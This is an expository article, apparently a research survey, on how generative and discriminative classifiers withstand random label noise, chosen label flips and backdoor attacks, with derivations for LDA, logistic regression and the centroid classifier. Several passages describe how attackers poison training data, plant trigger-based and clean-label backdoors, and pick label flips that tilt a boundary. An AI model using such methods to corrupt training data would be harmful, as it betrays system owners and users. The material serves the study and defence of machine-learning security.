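# Generative versus discriminative classifiers under training-data poisoning and backdoor attacks

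## Generative and discriminative classifiers, and how training data is poisoned

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers train a classifier by fitting its parameters to a large collection of labelled examples. Data poisoning is tampering with that collection. Someone who can alter some of the examples, or just their labels, can make the classifier less accurate overall, or make it fail in one particular way while it otherwise works normally. Many training sets are now too big to check by hand, and much of their content comes from strangers on the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites an industry survey in which organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

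A discriminative classifier learns to map inputs directly to labels. Most neural networks that classify images or text are of this kind. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then picks the class that best accounts for a new input. Researchers have hoped for some time that generative classifiers would be harder to fool, since they have to account for the whole input rather than a few features that happen to separate the labels. Data poisoning gives reason to doubt this, because a model that faithfully learns what each class looks like may also learn whatever an attacker has added to the training data.

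### Two ways of fitting the same boundary

Write x for an input and y for its label. A discriminative classifier models p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, or only the boundary between the classes. A generative classifier models p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, together with p(y), the frequency of each label. Their product is the joint distribution p(x, y), and Bayes' rule turns it into a prediction:

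p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x | k) p(k)

The denominator is the same for all classes, so the classifier just picks the class with the largest p(x | y) p(y).

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the textbook generative case. It describes each class by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own mean μ, and gives all the classes one shared covariance matrix C, which fixes the shape of the cloud. For two classes with frequencies π₁ and π₂, the squared terms cancel and the log-odds come out linear in x:

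log [p(1 | x) / p(2 | x)] = b + wᵀx, with w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and b = log(π₁/π₂) − ½(μ₁ + μ₂)ᵀw

Logistic regression, the textbook discriminative classifier, starts from the same expression b + wᵀx but assumes nothing about how x is distributed. It chooses b and w to maximise the probability of the training labels given the training inputs. The two methods can therefore draw the same boundaries and differ only in how the data determine b and w, so a false label harms them in different ways. In LDA, each example shifts the mean of the class its label names, and shifts it more the further the example lies from that mean. In logistic regression, an example affects the fit strongly when the model gives its label a low probability, and hardly at all when the model already confidently predicts its label.

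Naive Bayes, another old generative classifier, treats features as independent within each class, so p(x | y) is a product of one-feature probabilities. For yes/no features, such as whether a word is present, training consists of counting. The estimate of p(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, usually with a small correction that keeps the estimate from being zero. The log-odds are then log(π₁/π₂) plus the sum of log [p(xᵢ | 1) / p(xᵢ | 2)] over the features i.

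### Fast learning against low final error

Much of the later work comparing generative and discriminative classifiers starts from Ng and Jordan (2001). *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* compares how the errors of naive Bayes and logistic regression fall as the training set grows. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, because it converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes may converge to a worse one. But naive Bayes can approach its own limiting error, which may be higher, with far fewer examples. It estimates each parameter from a separate count, so with n features it needs only on the order of log n examples to bring all the estimates close to their true values. Logistic regression needs on the order of n examples to approach its limit. Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate predictions, because small errors in n terms add up. The proof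 therefore also requires that the log-odds seldom fall close to zero, which holds, for instance, when a fixed fraction of the features carries information about the class and the features are independent within each class.

Ng and Jordan compared the two classifiers on 15 datasets from a public repository. On most of them, as predicted, naive Bayes did better with small samples and logistic regression caught up or overtook it with larger ones. The exceptions were mainly datasets too small to show a crossover. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) reworked the theory for the logistic loss, which practitioners minimise in practice, instead of the count of training errors used in the 2001 proof. It again found that logistic regression needs on the order of n examples.

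Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, objected that the pairs do not match. Naive Bayes assumes independent features within a class, and so does the simplified LDA, with a diagonal covariance matrix, that served as its version for continuous data. Logistic regression makes no such assumption. A gap between the methods may then come from the independence assumption and have nothing to do with generative training. They added that the log-odds of naive Bayes need not be linear in x, so that its proper partner is a more flexible model, one that adds up an arbitrary function of each feature. (For yes/no features that complaint fails, since any function of a two-valued feature is linear in it.)

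They also repeated the experiments, and the two-phase pattern appeared on all eight continuous datasets with the diagonal covariance matrix and on six of the eight with a full one. Naive Bayes and logistic regression showed it on three of seven discrete datasets. Simulated data gave the claim less support. When the data were Gaussian with the covariance that LDA assumes, LDA did best at every sample size they tried. When the data were heavily skewed, logistic regression did better with large samples, and LDA had no convincing advantage with small ones.

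The same objection applies to poisoning. If LDA withstands bad labels better than logistic regression in some experiment, the reason may be its Gaussian assumption, and a generative classifier without that assumption may do no better. The 2001 result also does not imply any resistance to poisoning, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. On a poisoned training set, naive Bayes converges quickly to the poisoned frequencies.

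### How deep networks classify generatively

Gaussians and word counts are poor models of photographs and prose, and generative classifiers fell out of favour in the deep learning era until better generative models arrived. Most generative classifiers now use diffusion models for images and autoregressive models for text. Both kinds estimate log p(x | y) for each class and predict the class with the highest estimate.

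A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. The training procedure mixes random noise ε into an image x,

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where the step t sets how much of the image survives, and the network learns to predict ε from the noisy image and the class label. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such models into classifiers without any further training. Their procedure draws a random t and ε and adds the noise to the test image. It then runs the network on the noisy image once for every class c, with that class as the condition, and records the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖², where ε̂ is the network's prediction. After many draws it averages the errors and picks the class with the lowest. The justification is that the negative of the average error approximates a lower bound on log p(x |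 c), up to a constant and a choice of weights over t. If all classes are equally frequent, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ≈ exp(−error(c)) / Σₖ exp(−error(k))

All the classes share the same draws of t and ε. The error varies widely from draw to draw, but the difference in error between two breeds of dog is much steadier, and the choice depends only on that difference. Classification is still slow, taking 18 seconds on a single graphics card for one picture from a dataset of pets and about 1,000 seconds for one from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

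Generative classifiers have since become faster and more accurate. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) splits each image into 256 discrete tokens and scores them one after another. The model needs one pass for each class and each ordering of the tokens, while a diffusion classifier typically needs 100 to 250 evaluations per class. Averaging over 20 random orderings rather than using one raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9%. The largest model reached 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 82.7% for a discriminative baseline, a linear classifier on DINOv2 features, which are learned from images without labels. Poor accuracy is no longer a good reason to exclude generative classifiers from a comparison on natural images.

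For text, an autoregressive language model gives the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained such models with a special class token at the start of every text. To classify a new text, they put each class token in front of it in turn and computed

log p(x | y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

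The class with the highest total wins. Because every word contributes to the score, they expected less reliance on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but don't define the class. Their benchmark results matched this expectation.

The same language model can also serve as a discriminative classifier if the label comes after the text instead of before it. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in both ways. Their example is a one-line film review, "A three-hour cinema master class." In their direct method, the review comes first, and the classifier compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as continuations, p(y | x). In their channel method, the verdict comes first, and the classifier compares the probabilities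 of the review after each verdict, p(x | y).

The everyday term "generative AI" is therefore misleading here. A chatbot that reads an email and outputs "spam" is a generative model of text, but as a classifier it computes p(y | x) and counts as discriminative. Experiments on poisoned chatbots of this sort are not evidence about generative classifiers. But as Min and colleagues remark, a model that learns both p(x) and p(y | x) has the joint distribution, and so is generative in the literal sense, though it never scores the input given the label. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls language models with the label at the end "pseudo-generative".

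The placement of the label affects how well a model performs. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers, the networks behind today's language models, from scratch on nine text datasets. With twelve layers, the label-first models beat a discriminative network when labelled examples were few, much as the 2001 theory would suggest. With one layer, they no longer had this advantage, and only the discriminative network kept improving with more data. The label-last models generally did worse than the label-first ones on small samples and better on large ones.

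### Ways to poison a training set

The simplest attack, label flipping, changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. Random flips affect every class at the same rate. Statisticians call this symmetric label noise, and careless annotators can produce it without any attacker. Class-dependent flips occur at different rates for different pairs of classes. For example, an annotator may label cats as dogs far more often than as lorries. A table describes these rates, and each entry gives the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j. In chosen flips, an attacker selects the individual examples whose false labels will do the most harm. Goldblum and colleagues describe early experiments on support vector machines, which are discriminative classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. In these experiments, chosen flips poisoned even learners trained with a robust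 method.

A backdoor attack instead plants an association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label, the target, whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. In one demonstration from 2017, a small yellow sticker made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign; in another, a pair of glasses changed the identity a face recognition system reported. The attacker usually takes images from other classes, adds the trigger to each, and changes their labels to the target. Only the trigger connects these images with their new label, and since it is an easy pattern to learn, the model comes to rely on it. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an owner who tests it on ordinary data notices nothing.

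A person who looks through the training set may still spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their correct labels in place. But because these images already look like their class, the model can learn to classify them with little reliance on the trigger. One published method therefore first distorts the images towards other classes, which makes their real content harder to learn, and then adds the trigger.

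*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts attacks by whether the attacker modifies labels, inputs or both. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, the survey includes a method that plants a backdoor by changing only labels.

Generative classifiers are not generally immune to these attacks. Goldblum and colleagues recount an old attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter built on naive Bayes. The attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. After the filter trains on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, it gives legitimate mail a higher spam score, because naive Bayes relies on word counts. Suppose a word occurs in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones, so its presence favours "legitimate" by a factor of 50. If 100 new spam messages contain the word, it then occurs in 102 of 1,100 spam messages, and the factor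 drops to about 1.1.

Adversarial examples differ from poisoning, although the literature often treats the two together. To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input at test time until the trained model misclassifies it. A backdoor attack also requires altering an input at test time, but the same trigger works on many inputs, and it works only because the attacker poisoned the training data.

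The distinction matters because some of the best-known evidence for robust generative classifiers concerns adversarial examples. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a short code and reconstruct it. They compared these with discriminative networks on handwritten digits and on photographs of airplanes and frogs. The generative classifiers generally kept more of their accuracy under attack, and the attacker had to distort the images more to fool them. The protection varied by design and dataset. Against one strong attack, the best of four generative designs classified 66% of the photographs correctly, and the other three between 22% and 26%. On digits, the best classified 31% correctly and the rest under 10%.

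Li, Bradshaw and Sharma chose a two-class problem partly because two of their designs classified fewer than half the images correctly on the full ten-class set, CIFAR-10, even without an attack. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) reports that generative classifiers were robust on digits but that their robustness "completely breaks down" on CIFAR-10. Even undisputed robustness to altered inputs would not show that generative classifiers withstand poisoning. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma trained their models on clean data, so the models learned sound descriptions of each class, against which an altered input could stand out, whereas poisoning corrupts those descriptions.

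### Measuring an attack

For label flipping, the usual measure of damage is clean accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. A backdoor needs a second number, the attack success rate (ASR). To compute it, an experimenter takes the test inputs that do not belong to the target class, adds the trigger to each, and counts how many the model assigns to the target:

ASR = (triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target) / (all triggered inputs from other classes)

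ASR and clean accuracy have to be read together. A model that always outputs the target label has an ASR of 100% but, with ten equally sized classes, a clean accuracy of only 10%. A low ASR is weak evidence of robustness if the model has learned little.

Comparisons also depend on the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Some authors calculate it over the whole training set and others over the images outside the target class. For a generative classifier, the target-class share, meaning the share of examples with the target label that are poisoned, is more informative because the classifier estimates p(x | target) from all the examples with that label.

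Suppose there are K classes with m images each, and the attacker adds the trigger to a fraction r of the images outside the target class and relabels them. That moves r(K − 1)m images into a class that had m of its own, so

target-class share = r(K − 1) / (1 + r(K − 1))

With ten balanced classes, rates that sound small fill a large part of the target class:

| Share of non-target images relabelled | Share of the whole training set | Target-class share |
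|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |

A clean-label attack moves no images between classes, so if the attacker alters a fraction q of the whole training set, all of it within the target class, the poisoned share of that class is Kq. With ten classes, a "5% poisoning rate" can therefore mean a target class that is 31% poison (relabelling, counted over non-target images), 33% (relabelling, counted over the whole set) or 50% (clean-label, counted over the whole set).

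## Random label errors in linear classifiers

Random flips are the mildest kind of label error, because nobody chooses which labels to change, and they have the most exact theory. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, trace the subject to a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch, which showed that LDA withstands symmetric noise when its two classes are equally common. Logistic regression has almost the same property under the same assumptions, so the result gives little reason to prefer generative classifiers.

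The results below concern chance errors only, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, keeps separate from poisoning attacks.

### What symmetric noise does to LDA

Take two equally common classes with means m and −m and a shared covariance matrix C. Each training label is wrong with probability r, independently of everything else, and r is below ½. The examples labelled "class 1" are now a mixture, with a share 1 − r from class 1 and a share r from class 2. Their mean is

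(1 − r)m + r(−m) = (1 − 2r)m

and the examples labelled "class 2" have mean −(1 − 2r)m. The noise therefore pulls the two estimated means towards each other. It also makes each labelled class look wider, since each now contains points from both clouds. The covariance of a mixture is the covariance inside the clouds plus the scatter of their centres around the overall mean:

C̃ = C + mmᵀ − (1 − 2r)²mmᵀ = C + 4r(1 − r)mmᵀ

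LDA multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the difference between the means, which is now 2(1 − 2r)m. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term such as mmᵀ, yields

C̃⁻¹m = C⁻¹m / (1 + 4r(1 − r)mᵀC⁻¹m)

On clean labels LDA would find w = 2C⁻¹m. On noisy labels it finds

w̃ = w · (1 − 2r) / (1 + 4r(1 − r)mᵀC⁻¹m)

The fraction is positive, so w̃ points the same way as w, though it is shorter. The intercept remains zero because the labelled classes are still equally common and their means lie symmetrically about the origin. With unlimited data, LDA therefore draws the same boundary at every flip rate below one half.

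Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong (r = 0.2), m = (1, 0), and the two features have unit variance and correlation 0.5. Then:

- On clean labels, C⁻¹m = (4/3, −2/3) and w = (2.67, −1.33).
- On noisy labels, the means shrink to ±(0.6, 0), and the variance of the first feature rises from 1 to 1.64. The covariance between the features stays at 0.5.
- LDA then finds w̃ = (0.86, −0.43).

Both vectors give the boundary x₂ = 2x₁, and both classifiers err on 12.4% of correctly labelled test points.

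The noise changes LDA's probabilities but not its boundary. At the point (1, 0), LDA gives class 1 a probability of 0.94 when trained on clean labels and 0.70 when trained on noisy ones. The correct probability for the noisy label is 0.76. LDA's estimate is off because it models each class as a Gaussian, and the noise makes each class a mixture of two Gaussians. The boundary doesn't move because it depends only on means and covariances.

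Noise also makes the estimates less precise. Write d for mᵀC⁻¹m. In large samples, the variance of LDA's estimated direction grows by the factor

(1 + d) / (1 − 2r)² − d

which is about 5.1 in the example, where d = 4/3. LDA needs roughly five times as many examples to fix the direction as precisely as it would from clean labels.

The assumption of equally common classes matters a good deal. Cannings and colleagues proved that when one class is more common, LDA's boundary stays parallel to the best one but ends up in the wrong place, except at one particular distance between the classes. Symmetric flips mislabel more examples from the common class than from the rare one, so the rare class looks more frequent than it is, and its estimated mean shifts more than the common class's.

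One of their examples has classes in the ratio 9 to 1, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with independent unit-variance features and 30% of labels flipped. The best boundary is the line x₁ = 1.10, with an error rate of 7.0%. By their formula, LDA converges to x₁ = 2.02, with an error rate of 8.6%. The overall error rises only slightly because the rare class is a tenth of the data, but the noisy LDA recognises only 16% of rare-class examples, compared with 46% for the best classifier. In their simulations, two methods that do not model the inputs, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, came close to the best error rate as the sample grew, while LDA's error rate stayed above it. They describe LDA's robustness as "very much the exception rather than the rule".

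### Logistic regression keeps the direction too

Symmetric noise changes the probability of the label "class 1" from p(1 | x) to

p̃(1 | x) = r + (1 − 2r) p(1 | x)

This curve runs from r to 1 − r. The curve that logistic regression fits runs from 0 to 1, so logistic regression also has a false model of the noisy data. A 1989 theorem by Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, covers this situation. It concerns a response that depends on x only through one weighted sum wᵀx, and a method that assumes the wrong curve. The method still recovers the direction of w under three conditions:

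- its loss is convex in the fitted score;
- the expected loss has a proper minimum;
- given wᵀx, the expected value of any other weighted sum of the features is a linear function of wᵀx.

Logistic loss is convex, and it has a minimum because the classes overlap. The third condition also holds when w is proportional to C⁻¹m, even though the inputs as a whole are a mixture of two Gaussians. Within each class, the expected value of a weighted sum vᵀx given wᵀx is linear in wᵀx. These lines can differ between the two classes, but they coincide for this w. Logistic regression therefore finds the same direction as LDA. With balanced classes its intercept is zero by symmetry, so the boundary is also the same.

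Random label errors make the length of the coefficient vector wrong, and more data does not correct it. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports simulations in which the coefficient error of ordinary multinomial logistic regression, fitted to noisy labels, did not fall as the sample grew. The wrong length distorts the predicted probabilities but does not harm the decision boundary in the balanced two-class case.

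Under Gaussian assumptions, the two methods differ in efficiency, meaning how precisely they estimate the boundary from a given number of examples. LDA performs better on clean Gaussian data, as in the simulations by Xue and Titterington, because it uses a true assumption, but label noise reduces this advantage. Bi and Jeske (2010), in *The efficiency of logistic regression compared to normal discriminant analysis*, compared the large-sample error rates of the two methods when flip rates may differ between classes. Low noise affected both only slightly. At higher noise levels, logistic regression deteriorated less than the generative method, and it tended to tolerate noise better when the classes were close together. An older analysis, *The effect of errors in diagnosis and measurement*, also found that logistic regression compares more favorably with the Gaussian method when the data contain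 errors than when they don't.

In the two-dimensional example with clean labels, logistic regression needs about 20% more examples than LDA to estimate the direction equally precisely. With a fifth of the labels flipped, it needs about 8% more. LDA's lead shrinks, whereas one would expect it to grow if generative training protected against noise.

### Errors that mostly go one way

Now let the flips be class-dependent: annotators mislabel a share r₁ of class 1 and a share r₂ of class 2, with both below one half. Then

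p̃(1 | x) = r₂ + (1 − r₁ − r₂) p(1 | x)

For Gaussian classes this still depends on x only through wᵀx, so Li and Duan's theorem applies again and logistic regression keeps the direction.

LDA also keeps its direction under random label flips, even when the classes are not Gaussian. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses the fact that a linear discriminant has the same direction as a least-squares regression of the labels on the inputs. That direction is the inverse covariance of all the inputs together, multiplied by the covariance between inputs and labels. Flipping labels at rates r₁ and r₂ in the two classes leaves the first factor unchanged and multiplies the second by 1 − r₁ − r₂, so the direction stays the same. Least squares is a discriminative method, so LDA's stable direction does not come from modelling the classes.

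The threshold is another matter. Someone who knew p̃ exactly and predicted the more probable noisy label would choose class 1 wherever the true log-odds exceed

log [(½ − r₂) / (½ − r₁)]

This is zero only if the two flip rates are equal.

In a simple example, two equally common classes are centred at 1 and −1 on a single feature, with unit variance within each class. Annotators label 40% of class 1 as class 2 but make no errors on class 2. The correct boundary is 0. In the noisy data, only 30% of examples are labelled class 1, and their mean is still 1 because all of them are correctly labelled. The examples labelled class 2 have mean −0.43 because two in seven belong to class 1. LDA's pooled variance rises from 1 to 1.57. Its boundary moves to 1.22, which is the midpoint of the means, 0.29, plus a correction of 0.93 because class 1 appears rarer than class 2. The table compares this boundary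 with the large-sample fit of logistic regression.

| Classifier | Boundary | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Either method, clean labels | 0 | 15.9% |
| Exact prediction of the noisy label | 0.80 | 22.9% |
| LDA, noisy labels | 1.22 | 30.0% |
| Logistic regression, noisy labels | 1.24 | 30.4% |

Both methods shift the boundary in the same direction by nearly the same amount, past the point where the two noisy labels are equally likely. As a result, each recognises only about two in five members of class 1. The boundary's orientation is still correct in both cases, so only its offset, a single number, needs correcting, and a modest set of trusted labels would be enough to estimate it.

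Neither argument about direction covers label errors whose probability depends on the input. Frénay and Kabán, in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, give the example of mistakes that cluster near the boundary between the classes. Such errors can rotate the learned boundary as well as shift it, for instance if annotators make more mistakes on one side of the feature space than on the other.

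### When the data are not Gaussian

Symmetric noise has a simple effect on error counts. If a classifier has error rate R on true labels, its error rate on noisy labels is

R̃ = r + (1 − 2r)R

A classifier that is more accurate than another on true labels is therefore also more accurate on noisy ones. As Diochnos explains, a method that minimises the number of training errors can rely on this ordering, given enough data, and it needs no model of the inputs. But finding the classifier with the fewest errors can be computationally very hard when no classifier fits the data perfectly, so practitioners minimise a smooth convex loss instead. Convex losses do not in general preserve the ordering.

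Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Code the labels as y = ±1 and call y·wᵀx the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. Their result covers every "convex potential", meaning a smooth convex loss that never rises as the margin grows, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins. Logistic loss is one of these, and so is the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a well-known method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, Long and Servedio construct a dataset of four points, all with the true label +1:

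- one point at (1, 0);
- one point at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the flip rate;
- two copies of a point at (γ, −γ).

The boundary must pass through the origin. The line x₁ = 0 classifies all four points correctly, and without label noise, minimising a convex potential also gives a perfect classifier. With noise, the weights that minimise the loss misclassify both copies of (γ, −γ), or half the data.

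With clean labels, w₁ can grow without limit, which eventually puts every point on the right side. Label noise prevents this. A large w₁ gives each flipped copy of (1, 0) a very large loss, so w₁ settles at a moderate value. The other points lie close to the origin, where a moderate w₁ adds little to their scores. Raising w₂ now lowers the total loss, because it raises the score of (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it lowers the score of each copy of (γ, −γ). With logistic loss, 10% flips and γ = 0.05, the best weights are (2.92, 3.54). The scores are then 2.92 for (1, 0), 1.03 for (γ, 5γ) and −0.03 for the two copies of (γ, −γ), which are therefore misclassified.

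Van Rooyen and colleagues note that an intercept makes this dataset trivial, since a classifier can then label everything positive. Adding the mirror image of each point through the origin, with the label −1, creates two balanced classes, so labeling everything positive no longer works. The best intercept is then zero by symmetry, and logistic regression again gets half the data wrong.

LDA does no better on the mirrored data. For γ = 0.05, its weights are proportional to (1, 1.86) with or without noise, and they misclassify the same half of the points. By the least-squares argument, noise cannot change the direction of these weights, but the direction is already wrong with clean labels, whereas logistic regression succeeds with them.

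The failure does not extend to discriminative classifiers in general either. Long and Servedio found that neither stopping the training early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights helps. But Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the result to the restriction to linear separators, not to the losses or the algorithms. Van Rooyen and colleagues make the related point that under symmetric noise, p̃(1 | x) crosses one half exactly where p(1 | x) does, so a sufficiently flexible model, trained on enough data with any standard loss, will find the right boundary. However, flexible models need more data.

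### The unhinged loss and the centroid classifier

Van Rooyen and colleagues looked for a convex loss that keeps linear classifiers safe from symmetric noise. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yv), where v is the classifier's score. It stops at zero once the margin reaches 1. The "unhinged" loss drops the stop:

ℓ(y, v) = 1 − yv

It goes on falling below zero as the margin grows, so it is not a convex potential and escapes Long and Servedio's theorem. Averaged over random flips, the loss on an example with true label y is

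(1 − r)(1 − yv) + r(1 + yv) = 1 − (1 − 2r)yv

The noise changes only the slope of the loss, so the loss ranks any two classifiers in the same order as it would without noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that this is the only convex loss, up to scaling and shifting, that fully has this property.

Since the loss has no lower limit, some penalty must keep the weights finite. With the usual penalty on their squared length, training minimises

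1 − wᵀE[yx] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where E[yx] is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = E[yx] / λ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (2λ)

for equally common classes with means μ₊ and μ₋. The boundary is therefore perpendicular to the line that joins the class means. With the threshold at the midpoint, this is the centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest. Flips multiply w by 1 − 2r and have no other effect on it.

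The centroid classifier can be derived as a generative classifier, because LDA reduces to it when the covariance matrix is forced to be a multiple of the identity, so that each class is a round cloud of the same size. Van Rooyen and colleagues also derive it from a support vector machine, whose weights are identical to the unhinged ones once λ is at least the squared length of the longest input. For smooth convex potentials, including logistic loss, the direction of the weights approaches the same limit as λ grows, because a strong penalty keeps every score close to zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line. Heavily penalised logistic regression therefore turns into the centroid classifier and gets the same protection against random label errors.

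In experiments on Long and Servedio's points, with γ = ½ and 800 training examples, the unhinged classifier made no errors at flip rates up to 40%. A hinge-loss classifier with almost no penalty averaged 15% errors at a flip rate of 10%, and 42% at a flip rate of 40%. On iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the unhinged classifier averaged 13% errors at a flip rate of 40%, compared with 35% for the hinge loss. But on another standard dataset, the unhinged classifier misclassified 19% of test examples when trained on clean labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss, and it had the lower error rate only when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

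Long and Servedio answered in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) with another small dataset. All points again have the label +1, and the boundary passes through the origin:

- a quarter of the data lies at (1, 0);
- a quarter lies at (γ, √(1 − γ²));
- half lies at (γ, −2γ).

The line x₁ = 0 separates the data with margin γ, which can be any positive number below 0.0901. The unhinged classifier's weights point along the average of the data. For γ = 0.05 that average is (0.288, 0.200), and the score of the third point is 0.05 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.200 = −0.006. The classifier gets half the data wrong even when every label is correct, but it still meets van Rooyen and colleagues' definition of robustness because noise doesn't make it any worse.

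The weakness also appears on Gaussian data, in a milder form. In the two-dimensional example with correlated features, the centroid classifier ignores the correlation and uses the boundary x₁ = 0. It misclassifies 15.9% of test points at every flip rate, compared with 12.4% for LDA. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. They do not find this surprising, because the loss closely resembles naive Bayes with round Gaussian classes.

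### A benchmark on real tables

Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, tested ten algorithms on 14 public tabular datasets at 12 noise levels, fitting 42,000 models in total. One of the ten, Khiops, is a form of naive Bayes from Orange, the telecoms company where all three work. It cuts each numerical feature into intervals, estimates the frequency of each interval in each class, and weights the features to reduce the influence of redundant or useless ones. The frequencies make it generative, although the weights depart from a strict application of Bayes' rule.

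Le Baher and colleagues set the flip rate to the noise level times the rarer class's share of the data. At level 1, a dataset in which 25% of examples belong to the rarer class has 25% of its labels flipped. Half of the examples that carry the rarer label are then mislabeled, whatever the class balance. The share of labels flipped ranges from 1.8% in the most imbalanced dataset to 46.6% in the most balanced.

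Khiops performed very well overall and stayed quite stable as noise increased. So did logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, although Le Baher and colleagues had expected both to suffer. Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, did very well on clean labels but were among the worst with noisy ones. Every method collapsed at the highest noise level, 1.25, partly because the scale is defined so that this level flips more than half the labels in the three most balanced datasets.

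The benchmark also tested XGBoost, which builds decision trees sequentially, with the unhinged loss and with more common losses. The unhinged version was stable, but in most experiments it was much less accurate than the others. On two of the datasets, for example, symmetric losses such as the unhinged loss performed better only when the noise level exceeded 0.66.

In these results, simple, regularised models, including naive Bayes and logistic regression, held up better than flexible models that can memorise individual labels. The comparison between naive Bayes and logistic regression does not isolate the effect of generative training, because Khiops also selects and weights features, while the logistic regression uses a standard penalty on its weights. Still, if modelling the inputs gave strong protection against random flips, naive Bayes should have shown some advantage across the 14 datasets,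 but logistic regression held up about as well.

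## Label flips chosen by an attacker

Random label flips never rotate the boundary of a centroid classifier as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can rotate it with far fewer flips. Suppose two equally common classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with unit variance in every direction, so only the first axis carries information about the class. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels in each class moves the labelled means to (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0) and leaves the error rate at 15.9%.

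An attacker with the same number of flips can instead choose the tenth of class 1 with the highest values on the second, irrelevant axis, and the tenth of class 2 with the lowest. These groups average 1.755 and −1.755 on that axis. The points labeled "class 1" lose the first group and gain the second, so their mean moves to (0.8, −0.351), and the mean of the points labeled "class 2" moves to (−0.8, 0.351). This tilts the boundary by arctan(0.351/0.8), or about 24 degrees, and raises the error rate to 18.0%.

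The same flips do more damage to LDA and logistic regression, even with unlimited data:

| Classifier | Error, random flips | Tilt, chosen flips | Error, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 15.9% | 24° | 18.0% |
| LDA | 15.9% | 41° | 22.6% |
| Logistic regression | 15.9% | 43° | 23.2% |

LDA does worse than the centroid classifier because the flips also corrupt its covariance matrix, which the centroid classifier does not use. After the flips, each labelled class has a larger variance on the first axis (1.36) than on the second (0.88), so LDA gives more weight to the second. Heavily penalised logistic regression shares the centroid classifier's advantage, even though it is trained discriminatively, because it turns into the same classifier.

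A larger attack can disable the centroid classifier completely. If the attacker flips the labels of the 21% of each class that lie furthest from the boundary on the correct side, the two labelled means coincide and the classifier has no direction along which to separate the classes. Random flips would have to reach 50% to have the same effect.

### The influence of a single point

Moving one point x from a class of n examples to another of the same size changes the difference between the class means by about

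−(2x − μ₁ − μ₂) / n

The change is proportional to the distance of x from the midpoint. With 100 examples per class and the means above, flipping the label of a point 50 units from the midpoint shifts the difference between the means by 1, half its original size.

In logistic regression, with labels coded as 1 and 0, each example contributes

(y − p(1 | x)) x

to the gradient that training follows. The bracket always lies between −1 and 1, but x has no limit. Take the correct weights for the example, (2, 0), and a point at (10, 0). Labelled class 1, it contributes about 0.00000002 on the first axis. Labelled class 2, it contributes −10, and a point twice as far out would contribute −20. One mislabelled point can therefore have unlimited influence on either method if inputs are unbounded. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to points already in the dataset, so the danger is greatest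 when the data contain extreme values or when the attacker can also submit inputs.

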